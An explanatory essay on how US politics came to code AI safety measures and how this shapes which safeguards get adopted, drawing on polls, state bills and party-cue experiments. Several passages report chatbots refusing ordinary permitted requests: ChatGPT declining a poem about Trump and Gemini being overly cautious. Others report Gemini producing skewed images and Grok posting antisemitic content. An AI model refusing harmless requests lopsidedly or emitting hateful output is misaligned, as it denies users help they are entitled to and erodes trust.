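# How AI safety became politically coded, and how that affects which safeguards are adopted

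## What does it mean for a safety measure to be politically coded?

An AI safety measure, or safeguard, is a rule, test or technical limit that AI companies or governments set to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. A measure becomes politically coded when people come to see it as a sign of party or ideology, whatever it does in practice. This has happened to several measures in the United States since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some politicians and voters there see them as one party's programme, or as an attack on free speech and free enterprise.

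Suppose a chatbot refuses to help make a virus spread more easily, and on the same day refuses to tell a joke about a senator. Similar requests have been turned down in practice. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, blocked a request for help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. When a journalist asked Google's Gemini about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, it answered with a stock line about not helping with "elections and political figures", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. A tester for Android Authority got a joke about men from one version of Gemini, but five requests for one about women failed, as did requests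 for help with illegal activities.

In the best-known case, ChatGPT declined in early 2023 to write a poem about Trump's positive attributes and then wrote one for Joe Biden. A tweet about this drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. Semafor's reporter heard from inside OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that the company had never written a rule or designed any training to avoid Trump. One possible explanation was that human graders had marked down angry text, and much of the text about Trump is angry. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, reproduced the difference in mid-April but found in early May that ChatGPT would now write the Trump poem. In a version that a user posted to OpenAI's forum under the title *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, the refusal included the explanation that the model was "prioritizing safety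 and positivity".

That wording matters because a chatbot may refuse a question about viruses and a question about politicians in much the same way, with a short apology and an appeal to safety. Anyone can check the company's judgement about politicians by swapping the name in the prompt, but hardly anyone can check its judgement about viruses. A user who has caught the chatbot being lopsided about Trump therefore has some reason to doubt its virus refusals too, though only a weak one, since the two limits may come from quite different training and filters. Biology refusals can also block legitimate research. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research it stopped was legitimate, because the work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

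The joke and the poem fall under content safeguards, which limit offensive, biased or politically contested output. The virus request falls under catastrophic-risk safeguards, which are limits or tests meant to prevent mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Many refusals, such as those about picking locks, belong to neither group.

### Party, liberty and public opinion

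People often conflate three claims about a safety measure, each of which needs its own evidence: that it belongs to a party, that it threatens liberty, and that the public is divided over it along party lines.

Politicians' statements and recorded votes are the usual signs that a safety measure is linked to a party. If nearly all Democrats in a legislature vote for a measure and nearly all Republicans vote against it, the roll call shows the link, although it doesn't show whether members objected to the safeguard or to something else in the bill. Purchasing rules are a less obvious sign. In July 2025 President Trump, a Republican, signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the text of the order, names "DEI" (diversity, equity and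 inclusion policies, which Republicans associate with the left) as an example of ideological dogma. "Woke" is a term of abuse for progressive views on race and gender. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump spoke at the signing of "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. It is good evidence of how an administration views content safeguards, but by itself it is weak evidence of what companies did afterwards.

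The anti-liberty reading is the view that a measure mainly restrains speech, enterprise or private computing. It is often expressed in words such as censorship, permission and control. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* gives one of the strongest versions, describing safety work as "the infrastructure for automated censorship". That article blames one political camp, but the reading isn't tied to a party. A programmer who votes Democratic and publishes free software can think that a licence for AI models would be an outrage. People who value free speech highly don't automatically adopt this reading either. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed about 1,750 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* and found that people who valued free speech more attached slightly *more*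 importance to measures against dangerous output. The link was stronger in Germany than in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of a machine's output as speech in the same sense.

Among the public, the sign of political coding is a partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a poll question. A gap is weak evidence on its own because it may only reflect existing views on regulation. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, in their review of earlier research, that Democrats tend to favour government regulation more than Republicans do. Better evidence would be a gap that opens after party leaders take a position (a party cue), or answers that shift when only the name of the measure changes. Conversely, politicians may fight over a measure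 that most voters in both parties favour or have never heard of.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the institute's main job stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it would continue to examine. The administration evidently thought the word "safety" was a liability but still wanted the tests, though this doesn't show whether voters saw the word the same way.

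Some writers use "coding" for something people do on purpose. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, for instance, describes industries spending decades "deliberately coding climate as a left-wing hobbyhorse". Coding includes deliberate campaigns like this, but it also includes cases like the Trump poem, which nobody at OpenAI appears to have planned.

### Refusals, licensing and export controls

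A model refuses when it declines to answer a request, because of its training or an added filter. Refusals can be indirect. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), a study of joke requests, separates direct refusals from answers that suggest something else and from answers that give a kinder joke than the user wanted without saying so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 sends some biology and cybersecurity requests to a less powerful model and notifies the user. Refusal is broader than censorship, a term that *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reserves for refusals tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content. By that definition, the chikungunya case isn't censorship, and the Trump poem counts only if the model refused for that reason. A model can also refuse political topics without favouring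 a party. In tests between July and September 2025, refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 centred on articles about American political figures, with Biden first and Trump second, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

Licensing requires a company to get government permission before it builds or releases a model. The United States has no general licensing law for AI, but licensing can still exist de facto, when release depends on permission that no statute requires. Critics object that licensing restrains the publishing of software and invites regulatory capture, in which big firms shape the rules to keep smaller ones out.

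Export controls are limits on sending chips, software or models to foreign countries or foreign persons. In the AI debate they have mostly been used to keep advanced chips from China, and a person can support them on security grounds without caring about AI safety. They can also affect domestic users. In June 2026 the Trump administration put foreign export restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company said it could comply only by cutting off all its users, PBS reported. For the moment, the restrictions had the same effect in the United States as withdrawing a licence.

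### One word for two kinds of work

Much of the confusion goes back to a division between the research fields known as AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might escape human control. Engineers later turned that fear into research problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the reward it is trained on and how people can supervise work they can't easily check. AI ethics researchers start from harms that are already happening, such as software that treats people differently by race. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the two fields diagnose problems differently. When a system behaves badly, safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the unequal society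 the system learned from.

Ethics researchers have long complained that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, and the engineering side replies that "justice" is hard to turn into instructions for training a model. Mostly, though, the two sides ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. That figure probably overstates the separation, since about half of researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how they treated the other field. They found that 95.4% did not engage with it substantively and only 32 papers were openly hostile.

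Outsiders had even less reason to keep the two apart, and they came to use the word "safety" for both. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) describes how the meaning changed. "AI safety" first meant preventing a machine catastrophe. Researchers then raised the alarm about biased algorithms, and after ChatGPT companies hurriedly added "guardrails" against lies, bias and hate speech. When a guardrail overcorrected, as when an image generator might draw the American founders as Black, critics on the right took it as proof that the whole product was "woke". Elon Musk went further and tried to redefine "safety" as *removing* such limits, on the theory that an AI taught to lie is the real danger.

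Work on AI bias was also associated with a party from the start. The Biden administration's AI policy stressed protection against unlawful discrimination, a focus Trump described as "toxic" ideology, according to Brookings. Americans already associated discrimination with Democrats (political scientists call this issue ownership), but they didn't associate engineered viruses with either party. Because "safety" can refer to work on either problem, a listener who hears only that word can't tell which kind a politician is attacking. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance announced, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). In the same speech, he promised AI "free from ideological bias" (Madhani and Adamson 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*). He also said that not all safety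 concerns "go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

Even careful research doesn't fully separate the different meanings of "safety". Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked Americans separately about safety, bias and the promotion of "positive societal values", which received average ratings of 5.65, 5.54 and 4.55 on a seven-point scale of importance. But their safety question covered "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", which could include both a bomb recipe and an insult.

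### The American background

In the United States, Congress makes law for the whole country, and the president can direct federal agencies by executive order without a vote in Congress. States can pass their own laws unless a federal rule blocks, or preempts, them. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media use the single label "AI legislation" for laws on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI.

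Trump succeeded Biden, a Democrat, in January 2025, with Republicans in control of both chambers of Congress. Republicans do not all agree about AI policy, including preemption. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, rejects the administration's complaint that state AI laws form a "patchwork", and prefers a bill from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers.

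Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. While votes were still being counted, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported that they had 220 of the 435 House seats and 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents. When the new Congress sits in January 2027, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and set the agenda, but they won't be able to pass AI laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump, who stays in office for two more years, can veto those that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

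### Who can adopt a safeguard

Adopting a safeguard means putting it into practice and keeping it there, not just endorsing it in a poll or a speech. Developers have the most direct power over adoption, because they train the models, run the filters and choose what to release. Governments can legislate, issue orders and restrict exports. As large customers, they can also push developers towards more limits or fewer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company publicly refused, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

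Users also have a say, mostly by going elsewhere. The researchers behind the chikungunya proposal were using a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another company's model. Anthropic had adopted its safeguard and kept it, but the request could still go to a competitor.

Public support affects safeguards only indirectly, since voters don't decide which filters a model has. A voter may favour testing in a poll and never think of it again, while a company that expects to lose money over a rule will lobby against it for years. Roytburg and Miller argue that markets strongly favour capability, because profit depends more on what a system can do than on what it withholds. Even a popular bill must pass a legislature, and according to the 2025 state figures, roughly one AI bill in eight became law.

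Governments can also act without public demand. The export restrictions of June 2026 came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails. Anthropic said the letter containing the directive gave no specific details of the concern, Fortune (2026) reported.

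## How does a new technical issue acquire a party?

Few people know much about AI, but many still want the government to do something about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of people in the United States, Germany and Italy. When asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% correctly chose prediction over a fixed set of rules or a replica of the human brain. Yet 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. People can want intervention without knowing whether a particular bill would help, and an easy way to decide is to look at which party supports it.

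### From no view to a party's view

A voter who has never heard of licensing for AI models might read that a senator has proposed it, in an article that explains little else. If the article mentions the senator's party, she has a party cue. If she usually votes for that party, she can reason that the senator wants roughly what she wants, so licensing is probably a good idea. She can also use what she knows of the party to guess what the bill contains.

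In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison (2021) describes this as using the party as an information shortcut. It depends on trust, and a sensible person with little time might well use it. Robison contrasts it with an account more common among political scientists, in which the party is part of voters' identity. On that account, voters adopt the party's position because they want to remain good members of the group, and then explain away whatever counts against it.

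Party cues can also reduce support for a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments about an imaginary free trade agreement and varied which party favoured it. Support fell when people read that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. If people respond to AI policy the same way, a Republican with no opinion on licensing could turn against it on hearing that Democrats like it.

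A voter may connect a measure with a party even if no politician has mentioned it. Because of issue ownership, a bill against discriminatory software sounds Democratic to many Americans before they know who wrote it. Voters may connect the economics of AI with parties in a similar way. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America, and that politicians could easily exploit this.

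Finally, the voter may carry the association over to other measures. If she has learned that "AI safety" bills come from Democrats, she may judge the next one by its name. There is less evidence for this step, because participants in cue experiments usually judge one proposal at a time.

### Four partisan triggers

Voters can only follow politicians who have taken sides, so something must divide the politicians first. Jacobson and colleagues looked for the causes in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI. They identify four "partisan triggers", any of which can start a party fight or help to avoid one:

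- Problem definition: what lawmakers say is wrong. They may describe the same software as secretive or as racist, and the second description connects it to an older party dispute.
- Policy tool: what the law would make people do. A duty to notify customers asks little of a business, while audits, bans and new agencies raise the question of how big government should be.
- Stakeholders: who turns up to argue. Civil rights groups and business associations each have friends in one party, whereas academics can sometimes get a hearing from both.
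- Policy field: the existing area of lawmaking to which AI becomes attached, such as insurance or criminal justice. The field brings its own alliances and grudges.

Advocates have some choice of policy field because AI touches so many. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping" because political scientists call a policy field a "subsystem".

In December 2021, the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

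Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how AI should be governed. Formal regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans (53%) wanted governments to monitor AI and offer incentives without binding rules, and another 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did when asked whom policymakers should listen to.

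The partisan gap also varied by policy field. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%.

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans replied to the survey, so by a rough calculation a party gap would need to be about 17 points to be statistically significant. The parties could therefore have differed noticeably on whether to start regulating now without the survey showing a significant gap. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously, although legislators who answer an email about AI may not be typical.

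### How an Idaho bill lost its bias test

The researchers also followed four episodes of lawmaking through hearings, amendments and votes. The first began in Idaho in 2019 and concerned pretrial risk software, which judges can use when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. American courts often demand money, called bail, for release. The software offers another basis for the decision, a score meant to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime.

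Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill to regulate these scores. The original version required proof that a tool was free of bias and opened the documents behind the tool to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

At the committee hearing, the bill's supporters warned that the scores could let racial bias into the courts. Representative Hartgen replied that no such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, objected that cash bail was already unfair to people without money, and that the bill would delay fixing this real bias because of "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms.

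The supporters then changed their argument. Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. Chaney closed on the same point: "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box." The bill narrowly got out of committee. Legislators then removed the proof-of-no-bias requirement and kept public access, and the bill passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously.

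A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union had also helped to widen the subject by describing a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became more interested when they heard this. They could now think of the bill as being about government software in general, and leave aside the old argument over crime.

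Jacobson and colleagues take the case as evidence that a new problem definition can prevent a party split, and the sequence of events fits. But the unanimous vote has other possible explanations. Legislators had practical doubts about how anyone would prove a tool free of bias, so the requirement might have failed even if race had never come up. The bill also had powerful support from bail insurers, who lose business when risk scores lead judges to release people without money bail. Clayton had been central to drafting and amending the text. Republicans who might normally resist regulation had an established industry asking them for it.

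Whatever the reason, the compromise left Idaho with a law that let people inspect a biased tool but no longer required the state to show that the tool was unbiased before using it.

### Illinois and Colorado

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Both parties supported it, and Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill". In 2021 lawmakers proposed an amendment for employers who let AI alone decide which applicants get an in-person interview. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired.

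Another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", since it involved no fee, application or certificate. A small bloc of Republicans in both chambers still voted against it. The amendment had changed the problem from privacy to race and the tool from notice to reporting, so we can't tell from the vote which change put them off. The protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 also fell between the two votes and may have made any bill about race more divisive.

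The easy agreement of 2019 may have been what Jacobson and colleagues call a "pseudo-consensus", which hid a disagreement. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that a bare notice requirement would do nothing about discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans liked light rules for much the same reason, because such rules implicitly endorsed the use of AI, while Democrats hoped to build on them later.

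The contrast was sharper in Colorado, where a 2021 bill dealt with insurers whose use of AI in pricing might discriminate against protected groups. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations spoke in favour. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against.

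A year later Colorado took up a facial recognition bill that paused purchases by police and public schools, created a working group and set interim rules. Six academics testified or wrote in favour of it. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause on new purchases until there were rules. Republicans split, and some who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

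The Colorado cases suggest that Republican opposition doesn't simply depend on how strong a bill's tools are. The insurance bill asked companies to test themselves and report the results, with no enforcement, and it still divided the chamber by party. The facial recognition bill stopped government purchases outright and won Republican votes. The witnesses and the policy field seem to have mattered more. The target of the regulation probably did too, since the insurance bill put duties on private business while the facial recognition bill restrained the state. Seeing an issue as a threat to liberty works against bills that regulate business but can work in favour of bills that limit government.

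We can't separate the triggers more finely than that from these four episodes. In the insurance fight, the problem was racial discrimination, the witnesses came from opposing camps, and the field had long been contested, all at the same time. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not observe a party fight that killed a bill. All the cases predate ChatGPT.

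Other research gives some support to the general pattern. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that liberal outlets such as *The New York Times* wrote about AI more negatively than conservative ones such as *The Wall Street Journal*, and that concern about racial and gender bias helped to explain the difference. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied state AI bills more broadly in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* (2024). According to Jacobson and colleagues, that study found party divisions over consumer protection, but one party's control of a whole state government did not explain which states adopted AI laws. Economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation explained adoption better.

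Local officials in both parties became more supportive of regulating AI as it became widely known. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. Overall support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Republicans were still less favourable than Democrats to bias audits in hiring and to rules on AI in sentencing, by 0.39 and 0.40 points in the survey's statistical model. The difference on AI regulation in general was almost as large, at 0.36. This suggests that the older disagreement about regulation accounts for much of the gap on hiring and sentencing, and that race adds little in this group.

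### How strong are party cues?

In a typical cue experiment, people read a short invented text with a clear statement of which party supports a proposal. News stories contain more detail about the policy, and readers may have to work out the parties' positions from a stray quotation. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, therefore prepared two versions of each of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. He showed them to representative samples of Americans, totaling 12,177 people, and asked for their opinions on the policies. The cues had mostly modest effects.

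This is good evidence against the idea that people simply copy their party whenever a newspaper mentions its position, but it doesn't show how much parties influence opinion over several years. A person may see dozens of stories about the same proposal, and some of Skytte's readers probably already knew the parties' positions even when the article omitted them. But the effect of a single article may fade. In earlier experiments with opinion editorials, about half of the initial change in attitudes remained up to a month later, according to *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*. Some theorists expect the effects of party cues to fade faster than those of arguments, because people think less about the cues.

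The influence of party cues also depends on how much information people have. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to find out why cues work so much better in some cases than in others. Information about the policy weakened the cue, but getting people to think harder did not, perhaps because careful thought is of little use without facts. Most people know little about AI, and a proposal such as licensing is hard to explain in a headline. Cues could therefore be stronger for AI safeguards than for the average proposal in the news, though the experiments don't prove this.

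Party cues also weaken when people suspect the party's motives. In Robison's experiments, Americans who identified with a party read about a plan to privatise air traffic control or to change taxes. One group read only the arguments, a second also learned that their party supported the plan, and a third learned both that their party supported it and that lobbying or donations had influenced the party. Mentioning lobbying significantly reduced the effect of the party's endorsement in each of the first three experiments, which had about 5,000 participants in total, but a fourth experiment gave a notably different result.

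These details are evidence against both accounts of why people follow their party. Loyal partisans didn't dismiss the accusation, as we would expect if identity were decisive. If the party were only a shortcut, people should have worried less when the lobbyists were natural allies, such as unions lobbying Democrats, but they didn't in the two experiments that tested this. People still thought their party had the better arguments and expected the policy to turn out well, but they were less willing to support it. Robison's explanation is that people watch for self-serving leaders and resent being used, even when they might like the outcome.

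Such accusations are common in AI politics. Critics of licensing warn of regulatory capture, and critics of deregulation say that big AI firms paid for it. If Robison's result carries over, either accusation could weaken a party's influence over its own voters. But nobody in these experiments was asked about AI, and a voter who hears that both parties can be bought may just lose interest.

Experiments on AI have mostly tested arguments without party labels. Battiston and colleagues gave some of their 11,418 participants a fictitious political statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements tended to bring people's views closer together, because those who started out optimistic reacted more to the pessimistic statement and those who started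 out pessimistic reacted more to the optimistic one. Optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition.

These results suggest that political argument about AI need not polarise the public. But the statements did not come from a real party, and they were about jobs, so the results may not apply to catastrophic risk. Battiston and colleagues also note that parties had not yet taken strong positions on AI. Members of Congress have since given the public more cues to follow. When a reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, built a database of their statements and bills on AI, the results were "strikingly partisan".

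In a preregistered experiment, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied what a media message said and, separately, who delivered it, then measured support for regulating AI. This design can test whether the speaker matters more than the argument. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job losses from automation and the social effects of language models. Comparing the first topic with the others could show whether an issue that Democrats "own" produces a stronger partisan reaction. But the abstract reports no results, and Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July of that year, so it can't yet answer either question.

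The evidence about cues attached to a chatbot is firmer. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some saw a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, and ChatGPT persuaded them less than it persuaded a control group. A reputation for bias can therefore make people discount what a chatbot tells them, even when it is correcting a mistake.

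## How did chatbot refusals come to be read as censorship?

ChatGPT had a reputation for political bias within about ten weeks of its release. Republicans had for years accused technology executives of suppressing conservative views on social media, and *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) described conservatives as worried about "another Facebook". On a social network, censorship meant that the company removed something a person had written. A chatbot's refusal removes nothing, so to call it censorship, people had to believe that someone at the company had decided which opinions the chatbot could express, and the comparisons made in early 2023 seemed to prove this.

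### The poem tests

Complaints about ChatGPT began to spread after an article in *National Review*, a conservative magazine. Conservatives tried ChatGPT on affirmative action, transgender rights and drag queen story hours, and posted the answers. Some condemned it for refusing to use a racial slur even to avert a hypothetical nuclear apocalypse. AllSides, a site that rates media bias, reports in *Biased AI?* that one of its editors asked ChatGPT for admiring poems about Trump and Biden on 31 January 2023 and got only the one about Biden. A tweet posted the next day made the comparison famous. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter and had co-founded OpenAI, called it "a serious concern", and Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* confirmed a similar result.

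ChatGPT gave different people different reasons for refusing. In the case Guynn describes, it said it did not produce "partisan, biased or political" content. It told AllSides that it tried to stay neutral, but if neutrality had been the reason, it should have refused the Biden poem as well. In the exchange posted as *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, it cited a rule against promoting hate speech or glorifying people involved in "divisive or harmful actions", which a Trump voter could easily read as the company's judgment of Trump.

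Semafor reported that the conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov suspected engineers had "hard coded" such disclaimers. Their wording varied, which is some evidence against that, since a stored message should be the same each time. But the prompts varied too, and deliberate training could also have produced varied wording.

### How training produces a refusal

OpenAI published its own explanation, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, on 16 February 2023. The company said it builds a model in two steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of internet text, and picks up facts, grammar and some of the text's biases. In fine-tuning, human reviewers rate possible answers to example requests, and the company adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer.

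The reviewers follow written guidelines. Some are specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and others are vague, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. Since nobody can write a rule for every request, the model has to generalise from the examples. A company can also add a separate filter that blocks certain requests or answers, whatever the model would have done.

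A model can develop an unintended slant when it generalises from reviewers' ratings, as may have happened with Trump. The model receives the ratings without the reasons for them, so if a name often appears in badly rated angry text, the model may learn to avoid the name as well as the anger. This can happen even if no reviewer dislikes Trump and every rating is reasonable.

Guidelines that sound neutral can have the same effect. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid politically charged topics and to be careful with questions about marginalised or vulnerable groups. Americans disagree along party lines about which groups need such care, so many people will see a model as partisan if it is careful with some groups and relaxed about others.

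OpenAI said its guidelines prohibited reviewers from favouring any political group, and called any resulting bias "bugs, not features". It admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrongly refused requests and sometimes answered ones it should have refused. According to Semafor, OpenAI's staff had themselves noticed the unwanted refusals in the months after the release. These accounts all come from the company and people who worked there, who had an interest in calling the problem an accident. The Trump refusal had disappeared by early May, which could mean that OpenAI fixed a bug or that it gave in to complaints.

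Even if the slant was an accident, OpenAI still chose the reviewers, wrote the guidelines and decided which mistakes to fix first. It acknowledged that the reviewers' backgrounds could be a source of bias and said it was working on publishing aggregate information about the reviewers.

### Musk's alternative

Musk had started complaining before the poem tests. In December 2022 he tweeted, "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly." TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* objected that he was conflating the tendency of language models to make false claims with a mostly separate effort by companies to make the models less racist and sexist. His tweet treated the work on racism and sexism as a cause of the false claims. TIME also described influencers on the right who compared this work with social media companies' rules on hate speech and called both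 censorship.

At the end of February 2023, while recruiting researchers for a new company, Musk tweeted a meme in which "BasedAI" swept away "Woke AI" and "Closed AI". ("Based" is slang for unafraid to voice controversial opinions.) Igor Babuschkin, one of those researchers, said the aim was better reasoning and factual accuracy, and that Musk did not want a chatbot with fewer safety features than ChatGPT.

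OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly agreed with the critics. "We made a mistake," he told The Information, though he added that there were some lines AIs should never cross. Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'* quotes him more fully, as saying that the system "did not reflect the values we intended". This can't have been very reassuring to critics who already believed that OpenAI was putting its values into the product.

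In April, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT" because ChatGPT's makers were training it to be "politically correct". He argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, and he also called for AI regulation, according to Fortune (2023). The most prominent critic of "woke AI" was also worried about catastrophe, and he presented fewer political limits as a way to prevent it.

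Musk's company xAI introduced the chatbot as Grok in November 2023. *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and be useful to people of all political views, but also promised safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". xAI wanted Grok to have fewer content safeguards, but accepted the case for catastrophic-risk safeguards at least in principle.

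Removing political limits was also risky. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok went on to post antisemitic comments and invoke Hitler, according to Czopek (2025). Grok's training and the posts it draws on likely contributed too. Presumably xAI didn't intend this result, and OpenAI didn't intend the Trump refusals.

### Gemini's images

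Google released a new image generator in its Gemini app in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. Google stopped it from making images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

Raghavan (2024) explained the failure on Google's behalf the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, a picture of football players, because it had users all over the world. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense, such as pictures of people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and treated some harmless requests as sensitive.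 Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

Critics had a better case against Gemini than they had with the Trump poem. Google did not intend the bizarre images, but it had decided that Gemini should show a range of people, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided that ChatGPT should avoid Trump. One can defend Google's decision, as Raghavan did, and still see why a user who asked for Vikings thought that Google had put its social views ahead of the request.

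### Inquiries into AI "censorship"

The free speech clause of the US Constitution restrains governments, so a private company doesn't violate it by refusing to write a poem. Officials who wanted to act against chatbot "censorship" therefore needed another legal basis.

Montana's Republican attorney general, Austin Knudsen, drew on consumer protection and human rights law in a letter to Google six days after the Gemini pause, published by the Montana Department of Justice (2024). He was concerned that Gemini might withhold information from consumers to suit Google's political biases and might discriminate by race, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Montana AG Warns Google Over Potential Bias in Its AI System*.

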